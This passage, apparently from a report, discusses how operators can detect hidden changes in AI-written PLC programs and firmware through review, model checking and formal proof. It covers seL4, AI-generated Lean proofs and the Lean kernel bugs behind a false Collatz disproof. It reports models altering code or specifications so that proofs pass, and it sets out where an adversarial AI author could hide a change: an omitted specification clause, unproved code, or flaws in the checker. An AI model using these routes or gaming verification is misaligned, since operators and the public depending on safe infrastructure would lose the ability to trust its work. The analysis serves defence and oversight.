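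All of these systems searched for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something forbidden. They have a fair chance of catching a hidden change disguised as a memory error, because that would be a vulnerability. But code that runs the pump too long in rare circumstances breaks no security rule, so a reviewer has to know what the pump is for to recognise the code as wrong. It is unclear how well the newest models would recognise this kind of change.

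### Whether a second model helps

Adding a second model to review the code can catch hidden changes that the first one misses. If each model misses 51 percent of them and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 26 percent. If they miss the same changes, the second model catches nothing new. It can also add false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 17 percent of clean updates and these mistakes are independent, the two together will flag 31 percent.

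The available evidence is against independence. The coding agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment had failures in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Neither experiment involved reviewing code for hidden changes, so they don't show how far above 26 percent the real figure would be.

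Models can also share a weakness that an adversarial author can exploit, such as following insecure instructions hidden in comments. Shared weaknesses are likely to be most common when the same model writes and reviews the patch.

Combining different methods is more promising than combining similar models. A model that reads the source can detect a comparison with an unusual 32-bit value that random tests would almost never hit. A test that does hit that value shows the resulting failure, such as a tank overflowing, which is much harder to dismiss than a suspicious line of code. An operator can measure the benefit by planting harmless changes in the code, checking it with each method, and counting how many changes all of them miss.

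## Formal verification and what a proof rules out

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case, including those nobody tested. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can often find a proof for one program and one precise property. Such a proof can exclude a hidden change that no reviewer would notice and no test would trigger. But it excludes only changes that violate the specification, so an operator has to know what the specification requires.

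### A proof about the pump

In a simplified version of the pump patch, the controller reads the tank's level in every scan cycle and follows three rules:

1. If the level is 85 percent or higher, switch the pump off.
2. Otherwise, if the level is below 80 percent and the pump has been off for at least 120 seconds, switch it on.
3. Otherwise, leave the pump as it is.

The specification is that the tank's level never exceeds 100 percent. The proof assumes that the level rises by at most one percentage point between scans while the pump runs, and doesn't rise while the pump is off. It is easiest to prove the stronger claim that the level always stays below 86 percent.

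Suppose the level is below 86 at the start of a scan. If it is 85 or higher, rule 1 switches the pump off, so the level doesn't rise. If it is below 85, the pump may be running, but the level rises by at most one point before the next scan. In both cases, the next scan also starts below 86. Applying this step repeatedly, which mathematicians call induction, shows that if the level is below 86 when the controller starts, it stays below 86 for any number of scans.

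If an AI agent has added a hidden exception to rule 1 that keeps the pump running in one rare circumstance, the proof fails, because nobody can show that the pump is always off at 85 percent. The proof fails however rare the circumstance is and however innocent the code looks.

A model checker automates this kind of reasoning by examining every state the program can reach. If the level is a whole number from 0 to 100, the timer counts from 0 to 120 seconds and the pump is on or off, there are 101 × 121 × 2 = 24,442 states, which a computer can search almost instantly. If the tank can overfill, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that causes the overfill.

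For larger programs, many model checkers treat an input as an unknown in an equation and solve for values that break the property. They can often find a trigger value among 4.3 billion, which a million random tests would almost certainly miss. But some check only a limited number of scans and would miss a change that takes effect later. Covering all scans requires an inductive argument like the one above.

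When a program is too complex for a model checker, people can write a proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean. A proof checker, usually a small program inside the assistant, accepts each step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. The operator doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because an invalid step fails the check. The operator still has to trust the checker, the specification and the proof's assumptions.

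### Safety, functional correctness and information flow

The pump proof does not constrain the program when the level is below 85 percent. It would also hold for a program that does not start the pump on certain dates and leaves the hydrants dry. "The tank never overfills" is a safety property, which forbids a particular bad outcome and allows anything else. The waterworks could also require the pump to start whenever the level is below 80 percent and the pump has been off for 120 seconds. That would rule out the program that leaves the hydrants dry, but somebody has to think of each such property.

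Full functional correctness leaves much less room for hidden changes, because the specification fixes every output for every history of inputs. The three rules do this for the pump, since the past readings and the pump's starting state determine whether it should be on. A program that meets them can't hide a rare exception in how it controls the pump. But if the controller also sends network messages, the specification has to fix those too. Otherwise, the program could send any message and still meet the specification.

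Information-flow properties address leaks. Suppose the PLC stores the password for a maintenance account and sends the supplier a status message every minute. The property might require that the messages reveal nothing about the password. To prove this, someone shows that two imaginary runs with the same sensor readings but different passwords produce identical messages.

| Hidden change | "The tank never overfills" | Full functional correctness | Information flow |
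|---|---|---|---|
| Pump runs past the full mark in a rare case | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
| Pump fails to start in a rare case | Possible | Excluded | Possible |
| Spare bytes in the status message carry the password | Possible | Excluded if the specification fixes those bytes | Excluded |
| Timing of the messages reveals the password | Possible | Excluded if the specification fixes the timing | Excluded if the model includes time |

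A supplier who calls a controller "verified" could mean any of these, or something weaker. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that people use the word for properties as modest as the absence of division by zero.

### seL4, CompCert and the HACMS helicopter

The best-known proof of full functional correctness is for the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4's C code behaves precisely as its specification describes "and nothing more", in the words of the seL4 project. For some processors, another proof shows that the binary matches the C code, so that proof would fail if the compiler had introduced a change. Other proofs show that the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality between programs, if the system is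 set up correctly.

Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the effort for the original proof at 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, estimates about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design, programming and new research. The proof script was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Heiser argues that traditional high-assurance development costs as much and provides no guarantees, but concedes that only highly reusable software justifies the expense, which would rule out a pump patch for one waterworks.

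The proof assumes that some parts of the system work correctly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory directly. The proofs cover only single-core configurations so far. Reviewers can use this list to see where a hidden change could still be, and they can read about 1,500 lines of code far more carefully than an entire operating system.

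The project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This contrast is strong evidence that the proof prevents accidental bugs, and it is also a reason to check carefully what a proof covers.

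CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. Researchers tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to find compilers that translate them wrongly. They report, in a passage that seL4 quotes, that as of early 2011 CompCert was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could not find such errors, after about six years of processor time. They had earlier found errors in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover at the time.

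In the 2010s, the US military's research agency, DARPA, tested verified software against professional attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the mission computer of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter around seL4. The attackers started with control of one part of the computer, which ran ordinary Linux software for a camera. They could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser writes that no one compromised the seL4-based system.

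These tests show that verified isolation can withstand skilled attackers who already control a neighbouring program. They did not cover attackers who write the protected software themselves. If the flight-control software had contained a hidden change, seL4 would have protected the altered software just as reliably.

### Model checking for PLC programs

PLC programs suit model checking because they repeat one loop and many store few values. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built a tool called PLCverif for its own control systems. CERN began using it internally in 2019 and made it open source in September 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022).

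CERN later verified a complete safety program for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams and has far too many possible configurations to test them all. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how three independent teams divided the work. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another verified it. The teams corrected the discrepancies they found until the program matched the formal requirements. Separating the teams should also help against hidden changes, because the program's author does not choose the properties being verified.

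The program used some of Siemens' closed function blocks, whose code the verifiers could not read. The verifiers studied the documentation, simulated each block and wrote their own version that behaved the same in every simulated scenario. For one monitoring block, their version was about 100 lines long. This is reasonable for code written in good faith, but the proof covers the substitute rather than the code that runs. If the original block contained a hidden change that no simulation triggered, the proof would not detect it.

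Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, applied model checking directly to hidden changes that lie dormant until a trigger occurs. They first had to fix a problem with existing verifiers for ladder logic, which discarded the contents of function blocks when translating a program. In a public set of test programs, the hidden changes were inside those blocks, so the clean and altered programs were practically identical after translation.

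The tool detected all 30 altered programs when the function blocks were included, and identified the trigger for each. It proved 29 of 30 clean programs safe and was inconclusive on the last. On a set of programs modelled on a water treatment plant, it detected 149 of 150 hidden changes with no false alarms, but only by approximating some instructions. A stricter mode, which leaves out what it can't translate faithfully, detected 75. On a newer version of the set with more difficult arithmetic, detection fell to 49 percent even with the approximations, because the solver ran out of time. An operator could reject any program for which the check is inconclusive, but this would also reject some good programs.

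All 30 changes in the first set made the controller hang, which the tool treats as a violation even if nobody has written a property. A controller that runs a pump too long still finishes every scan on time. Dantas and colleagues say that a change is out of scope if it neither hangs the controller nor violates a stated property. Their tool could find the overfilling pump only if somebody had specified that the tank must not overfill and had modelled how it fills.

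### AI-written PLC programs

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used PLCverif to judge PLC programs that AI systems had written for 117 small tasks. The researchers, mostly at the Chinese manufacturer Midea and its robotics subsidiary KUKA, tried seven language models with several methods. A program passed if the model checker confirmed at least 80 percent of its properties.

| Method | Model checker also helps during writing | Mean pass rate | Best model's pass rate |
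|---|---|---|---|
| SemaPLC without its tools | No | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| LLM4PLC | Yes | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | No | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | Yes | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | No | 72.6% | 82.1% |

SemaPLC, which compiles and runs each program while writing it and uses the model checker only for the final judgement, had the best results. The methods differ in too many ways to show that running a program helps more than model checking it. A program could violate one property in five and still pass, so the pass mark is suitable for comparing methods but not for deciding whether to install a program.

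The properties came from an existing benchmark, and PLC engineers who audited them found defects in 43 of the 117 tasks. The researchers corrected errors that included wrong constants, contradictions and tautologies. A tautology is true whatever the program does, so code with a hidden change would still satisfy it.

The model checker also reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. The pump patch has timers, so the waterworks might have learned nothing about it from this set-up. This is a limitation of the tools, not of model checking itself, since Dantas and colleagues' tool detected all 50 timer-triggered changes in each version of the water treatment set.

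Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, came closer to testing full functional correctness. They compared every output of an AI-written program with those of a reference program after every scan. Across 301 tasks, eight models and four methods, 84 percent of the programs compiled and 72 percent matched the reference on every scan. When the researchers rechecked 157 programs that had failed, comparing only the final outputs missed 98 of the failures, and comparing every fifth scan missed 34.

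A match in this test is still not a proof, because the typical task had only 15 scans, and code with a rarely triggered hidden change would probably match the reference on all of them. Like Tu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues measured honest mistakes, so their results don't show how often a checker would catch an author who knew the properties.

### How far AI has cut the cost of proof

In 2026, AI systems began to write complete proofs that previously took experts years. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the core of Iris, a framework for proving things about programs whose tasks share memory. Without expert help, the model proved all 4,257 lemmas in that core, which are smaller theorems that larger proofs rely on, and another 217 about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. A single difficult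 lemma can take an expert hours or days. Earlier AI provers had proved 12 to 48 percent of the theorems they attempted, and those theorems were mostly easier.

Iris is public, so the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. That is less of a concern for 72 further lemmas, which the model proved in Lean before anyone had ported them. In both cases, though, people had already written the definitions and chosen which lemmas to prove.

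Other projects report large savings in labour:

- Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes models that translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and verified 97 percent of the translations on their own. People spent about two days on the six hardest. The company estimates that the verification would have taken 2.5 person-years by hand.
- The organisation behind Lean describes a 39,000-line proof about a programming language's safety checks. With Claude's help it took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. People still had to supply the new proof strategies.
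- *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system proved up to 77.6 percent of a test set of seL4 theorems, and reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1 percent on average.
- *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a system that verified 128 of 129 functions across eleven Rust modules, fully succeeding on ten of the modules. In another study that it cites, the best combination of model and agent solved over 80 percent of 849 tasks from real projects.

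The human baselines for the first two are estimates by people who had just finished the work with AI, so the exact savings are uncertain, though there clearly were some. Maintenance should take less work too, because a proof needs repair whenever the program changes, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points to growing evidence that language models are good at these repairs. A waterworks that changes its delay from 120 to 180 seconds might get an updated proof with the patch.

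Deciding what to prove has not become easier as quickly as producing proofs has. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has changed the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them. According to *FM-Agent* (2026), specifications are harder to write by hand for AI-written code because developers understand the code less well. A few pages of requirements may be enough for a pump, but specifying the firmware beneath it could take more work than the proof.

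### When the premises fail

Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Dual_EC, the random number standard with the suspect constant Q, shows how serious that gap can be. A program could be validly proved to implement the standard correctly and still have the weakness. Verification would even require keeping it, because a program with a safer Q would no longer meet the specification. Proving that the output is unpredictable would require assuming that nobody knows Q's secret counterpart, which is the point in dispute.

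The same kind of proof would have caught the change at Juniper, where somebody replaced the company's own Q in 2012, if the specification had still contained the original value.

Honest mistakes can also make a proof weaker than it appears. In October 2025, two companies announced proofs for 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube, a system that imitates a processor and produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that only 51 had complete and correct proofs. One theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, which is impossible, so the theorem was true but covered no cases. Theorems about loading two or four bytes from memory compared the system with an instruction that loads one byte. Some other proofs were unfinished or missing.

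A standard set of processor tests also exposed a bug in a jump instruction that had a proof. The theorem covered only jumps whose destination, before a final correction, was a multiple of four, and the bug occurred in other jumps. The proof checker had worked correctly, because it checks a proof's steps, not whether the assumptions are sensible. Gunton recommends testing the claims and having new people and an AI review them before announcing a result.

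A proof also has to cover all the code that runs. For the pump patch, a proof about the ladder logic assumes that the compiler, the runtime and the firmware execute it as modelled, and the waterworks usually can't read any of those. Even seL4's verification still has gaps of this kind. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison describes a long-standing one between the proofs about the kernel and any proofs about programs running on it.

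Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change their values. Heiser says that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave in this way. The confidentiality proof for seL4 also doesn't cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes. Sison reports that the effort to prove there are no such leaks relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, which chip makers would have to honour.

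The pump proof assumes that the sensor reports the true level and that water enters only through the pump. If the sensor sticks at 70 percent, the verified program keeps the pump running, as its rules allow, until the tank overflows. Heavy rain could fill an open tank even with the pump off. The float switch near the rim gives some protection against a stuck sensor because it doesn't depend on the same reading, but it can't prevent rain from overfilling the tank.

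## When the AI also writes the specification and the proof

A proof checker rejects invalid steps, so it shouldn't matter who wrote the proof or why. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) argues that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the proof assistant Lean checks every proof. The project is a favourable case for this argument because, although AI systems wrote the proofs, the code was existing cryptographic software and the definitions of correct behaviour came from separate libraries.

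The argument is weaker when one AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, as might happen when an agent turns a plain request into a finished pump patch. The waterworks then depends on the specification requiring what its staff want, the proof covering the code that runs, and the checker accepting only valid proofs. In 2026, people found failures of all three kinds. Most were honest mistakes, but they show where an adversarial author could hide a change.

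### Specifications that require too little

The specification of a single function usually has two parts. The precondition is what the function may assume about its inputs, and the postcondition is what it guarantees about its output. Suppose the controller needs a function that returns the highest of the last few level readings, and an AI writes this:

Specification: the result is at least 0.

Program: return 0.

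The proof is valid because the function returns 0 and the specification requires a result of at least 0. But if the readings are 50, 30 and 70, the function still returns 0, and a controller using that result would keep filling the tank as if it were empty. This specification is weak because it accepts far too many wrong answers, though it excludes some, such as −5.

A vacuous specification rules out no program behavior. Its postcondition may be a tautology, such as "the pump is on or off", or its precondition may be impossible to meet, as in the SP1 Hypercube theorem that assumed a value was both 0 and 1.

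An adversarial author would probably leave out a single clause rather than write a vacuous specification, which a careful reader could recognise. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an innocent example. A function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written specification required the result to have the right length, but not to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted [9]. Every clause was true and sensible, so a reviewer would have had to notice that one was missing.

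### How often AI-written specifications fall short

Researchers often report a single figure, the share of AI-written programs that a verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues argue in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) that this figure mixes up three questions, which they call surfaces.

| Surface | Question | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptance | Did the verifier accept the proof? | A program that guarantees nothing about its output |
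| B: binding | Does the guarantee refer to the separate specification? | A specification that requires only "at least 0" |
| C: fidelity | Does the specification accept right answers and reject wrong ones? | A requirement that no test case covers |

In a repeat of an earlier team's method, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of the 164 small programming tasks in HumanEval ten times. It wrote its programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, which accepted 99.1 percent of them. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs had a guarantee that referred to the specification, and 94.7 percent had no postcondition. For those without a postcondition, Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish.

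The earlier team's method wasn't faulty. Its prompt included an example without a postcondition, and the model copied the pattern. But the 99.1 percent figure should not be read as the share of programs proved correct. The test for surface B is crude, because it rejects a good guarantee if the model wrote it into the program instead of the specification. However, at most 3.4 percent of the accepted programs could have had their guarantee there.

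Vempaty and colleagues' own system accepts a program only if it passes surface B. Even so, 11.48 percent of its verified programs on one set of Rust programming tasks, and 14.82 percent on another, failed tests that the system had no access to. Faulty specifications are the most likely cause, but the failures could also come from the system's translation of each program from Dafny into Rust, or from errors in the tests.

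Wang and colleagues ran a larger study of 13,716 AI-written files for 762 tasks in Rust. They looked for vacuous specifications, tested each specification on examples of right and wrong behaviour, and used the verifier, Verus, to try to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Of the files that Verus had accepted, only 42.3 percent passed all three checks. The examples alone exposed problems in 23.6 percent. Models and methods with higher acceptance rates did not consistently produce better specifications, so an operator can learn little from a supplier's acceptance rate about what the supplier has proved.

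The comparison with the reference probably makes the AI-written specifications look worse than they were, because Verus may fail to prove that two specifications are equivalent even when they are, and some of the references were wrong. The researchers selected 61 references for review and labelled 36 as probably defective. When they restored a missing guarantee to one reference, 10 of the 11 files that had disagreed with it now matched it, so the AI had evidently included the guarantee in those ten.

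In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores, from 28.05 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 1.22 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct example for its task and reject every wrong one, and a model had to prove that the specification accepted the correct ones. The proofs were a large part of the difficulty. Even for specifications that experts had spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing for the same 164 tasks, the best model could complete the proofs for only 30.49 percent. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models wrote bad specifications. Newer models have since replaced all six that the researchers tested.

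For firmware, which is often written in C, the closest evidence is *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models 303 C functions and asked them to add whatever the verifier VeriFast needed for a proof. VeriFast accepted 31.4 percent of the results. About 94 percent of the errors they analysed came from the models' unfamiliarity with this kind of verifier, which newer models may well have overcome.

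The models were supposed to add annotations without changing the code's behaviour. In about 9 percent of cases they changed what the code did, and in about 8 percent they changed the meaning of its preconditions or postconditions. These changes may only have been a way to make the proof succeed, but the verified program is no longer the one somebody approved. A waterworks that sends out a pump patch for verification should check that the returned patch has the same behaviour and specification as the original.

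### A wrong constant in a verified library

Experts also make mistakes in specifications. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported a specification mistake in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The library implements ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key.

One step in ML-KEM multiplies a number by 3,329, divides the result by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder, so to divide by 16 they add 8. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and belongs to a neighbouring step that divides by 3,329. With a divisor of 16 and an input of 0, the specification gave 104 instead of 0.

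The program used the right constant, so it did not match its specification, and a real attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the error. But according to Symbolic Software, the library's build settings made the verifier accept that part without checking it, while the documentation listed it as verified. The error had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024.

Symbolic Software was in a dispute with Cryspen and is not a neutral source. A week earlier, it had published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked it on GitHub, closed its proposed fixes, accused it of bad faith and then adopted the fixes. In a general response that Symbolic Software quotes, Cryspen said that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, attributed two of the reported flaws to code outside the proofs, and welcomed reports of any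 bug that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software reported the wrong constant in reply to that invitation, so Cryspen's response does not address it.

Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, whichever side they take in the dispute. In Cryspen's favour, the program computed the right values, so this error did not put anyone's keys at risk. The error was also detectable, because the program and the specification disagreed. If one AI had misread the standard and then written both, they would have agreed, and the proof would have succeeded.

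### What the lean-zip proofs left out

By April 2026, ten AI agents had written a compression library called lean-zip and Lean proofs of its correctness. A controller might use such a library to unpack a firmware update. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

That is a useful guarantee, but a program that left all data unchanged would also meet it. The theorem also does not cover compressed files from other programs, including files made by an attacker. The developers proved further theorems about the compression format, and a reviewer would have to read those too before relying on the library.

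kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author set a Claude agent to attack the library over a weekend. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 test runs. They found no memory faults in the verified code. They did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that every compiled Lean program depends on, and it affected every version of Lean up to that time. They also found a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems at all.

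This is a strong result for the verified code, although it is partly due to Lean's design, which prevents many memory faults even in programs without special theorems. The test would have missed most hidden changes because the fuzzers checked for crashes and memory faults, not wrong output.

Both faults were in code that the proofs did not cover, as were the errors that Csmith found in the compiler CompCert. When an AI writes the whole library, it also decides which code the proofs cover. An adversarial author could prove difficult theorems about the compression and put the hidden change in the unproved archive reader, so an operator needs to know both what the author proved and which code has no proofs.

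### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Lean's proof checker, the kernel, is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. If it accepts a proof of even one false statement, such as 0 = 1, an author can use that statement to prove anything, including that the tank never overfills, for a program that never reads the level.

In July 2026, the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually leads to 1 from any starting number. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on July 25. It also passed nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey.

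On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in the kernel and reported a much shorter example. The kernel had failed to check part of one kind of definition. An hour later, the developers had a fix that added the missing check. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, announced a corrected version dated the same day in its release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published an account of the failure, and skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces long extracts from it. Nanoda made the check that the kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug of its own. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug and a fix had come out a week before, but the disproof got through because the copy of nanoda that checked it was a week old and lacked the fix. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had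 seen the report about nanoda.

A proof written in good faith would almost never trigger either of these bugs. The disproof passed because its construction exploited both together. The case is therefore good evidence of what an author with a capable AI model can do deliberately, but not of how often checkers wrongly accept honest work.

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, noted that the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, require formal verification. He advised organisations that use Lean for critical software to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel, and quoted de Moura's prediction that "[t]his is going to keep happening."

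More bugs came to light that summer, many of them through AI. A few days before the Collatz disproof, the developers had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026)). On August 10, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed several more. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from August 21, credits OpenAI's internal models with helping to find or exploit some of the next group. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean apparently approving a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The cause was a flaw in Lean's text handling, outside the kernel, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains. The developers have since fixed it.

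### The developers' defences

Lean's developers have never recommended relying on the editor's check marks when a proof's author might be hostile. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to deceive the checker. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

For such proofs it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the author's proof in an isolated environment, so that hostile code can't reach the user's system. Outside that environment, it runs the kernel on the finished proof again and checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file. This last check would catch an AI that had quietly replaced "the tank never overfills" with a theorem that is easier to prove.

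Comparator would have stopped an attempt to exploit the bug Hulin found, but not the Collatz disproof, because comparator relied on the same kernel. It can now also run nanoda (Lean FRO's *Comparator*). By February 2027, Lean FRO plans to ship comparator with Lean, along with a command that rechecks a proof with every kernel in the package.

Using several checkers helps only if they don't share bugs. The Collatz disproof supports using several, since it needed two separate bugs. But the official kernel's bug was also in lean4lean, a third checker, because its developers had carried over the relevant part of the kernel's design. Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs from August, but rejected two others. Separately written programs can fail on the same input, as those by Knight and Leveson's students did.

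Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, had 36 entries by late November 2026, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. The official Lean kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs, but some other entries accepted a few. A perfect score is mainly evidence that a checker's developers have dealt with known errors, and a hostile author would look for an error that isn't in the collection.

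Another defence is to keep the kernel small. After the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic. He refused to gloat, since people have found similar bugs in Isabelle. Commenters on Hacker News compared Lean with HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is about 500 lines long. Lean's kernel does much more, including evaluating recursive functions, so it has more places for a bug.

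An operator can store a proof and check it again whenever someone fixes a bug in a checker. A proof that exploited the bug will then fail, though the pump may have been running the code for months. If the operator uses current versions of two or three checkers, their soundness is probably the safest assumption in the argument. But an author who also writes the specification doesn't need to fool a checker, because leaving out a clause is much easier and later versions of Lean won't detect the omission.

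Tools for PLC programs usually offer less protection. Many model checkers report only whether a property holds and don't produce a proof that another program could check. The operator then has to trust the whole tool, which is typically much larger than Lean's kernel.

### What people still have to write and read

In Lean FRO's Hex project, a collection of verified algebra libraries, people write the specifications and AI agents write the code and the proofs. The organisation reports that the libraries are already competitive with the best unverified ones. Algebra suits this arrangement because mathematicians have defined the right answers, but there is no standard definition of a well-run waterworks.

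Operators can still safely leave some work to the AI. Nobody has to read the proof, however long it is, if checkers that the AI doesn't control accept it. Operators also don't have to check the code line by line for violations of the specification, although they may still want to look for behaviour that the specification doesn't cover.

People who know the plant have to supply the requirements, which should cover both what the pump must always do and what it must never do. They should ideally list these before looking at anything the AI has written, because a reader who starts from the AI's specification will tend to check the clauses that are there and overlook any that are missing.

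If an AI turns that list into formal language, a person has to read the result, including every definition it uses. A clause that requires the pump to stop at a "high level" gives little protection if a definition elsewhere sets the high level at 200 percent. The same person should read the assumptions, such as the pump proof's assumption that the level sensor works. They also need a list of the code that the proof doesn't cover, because that code still needs ordinary review and testing.

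People can also test a specification by breaking a correct pump program on purpose, for example by letting the pump run to 95 percent, and trying to verify it again. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification has a gap. Yang, Li and colleagues' wrong examples work in much the same way. Someone other than the AI that wrote the specification should choose the faults, because that AI might pick only faults that its specification catches. Even then, the test can reveal a gap only if somebody thinks of a fault that the specification misses.

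Staff at a waterworks could read a complete specification for a pump patch, but for a controller's firmware, that could be as tiring and unreliable as reading the code. People might do better to specify only the few most important properties, such as that a stop command always reaches the motor, and have the AI prove those. The rest of the firmware would remain unproved, so the operator would have to rely on review and testing to find a hidden change there.

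## What operators can demand and how they limit the damage of a missed change

Most operators could run only a few of these checks themselves. A typical waterworks employs people who know pumps and controllers, but it may have nobody who can write a proof or reverse-engineer a binary. It receives its firmware without the source, keeps equipment for decades and regularly faces pressure to install urgent updates. It therefore has to persuade others to do much of the checking, and run the plant so as to limit the harm from a missed change.

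### Who can run which check

| Check | Pump's control logic | Controller's firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and compare | Operator, on a second engineering station | Supplier, or a laboratory with the source |
| Test the compiler with DDC | Supplier, or a laboratory with the compiler's source | Supplier, or a laboratory with the compiler's source |
| Attest the device | Operator, if the controller measures its logic | Operator, if the controller supports it |
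| Read the code | Operator | Supplier or laboratory; specialists can study the binary |
| Test the behaviour | Operator, on a spare controller | Operator, but only from the outside |
| Prove properties | Operator, with specialist help | Supplier, or a laboratory with the source |

The supplier can run every check in the table, but the adversarial author may be one of its own employees or AI agents. A laboratory with access to the source code can check it more independently. The laboratory needs to examine each firmware release only once for all the customers who install it, so the cost per customer can be low. When a patch is written for a single waterworks, there are no other customers to share the cost of checking it.

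### What the rules and guidance cover

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers AI that runs in the plant, such as a model that predicts when a generator will fail, but not firmware or patches that an AI wrote. The nearest passage is about plants "where AI is actively updating control logic", for which the agencies recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors or points at which a person has to intervene. Siemens launched its engineering agent four months later. An engineer can install a patch drafted by such an agent even if the plant runs no AI.

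In voluntary guidance, the agencies also advise operators to ask suppliers how AI is embedded in their products and to request a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. A supplier could truthfully say that a controller contains no AI even if an AI wrote all its firmware, and the list would not normally show who wrote each component.

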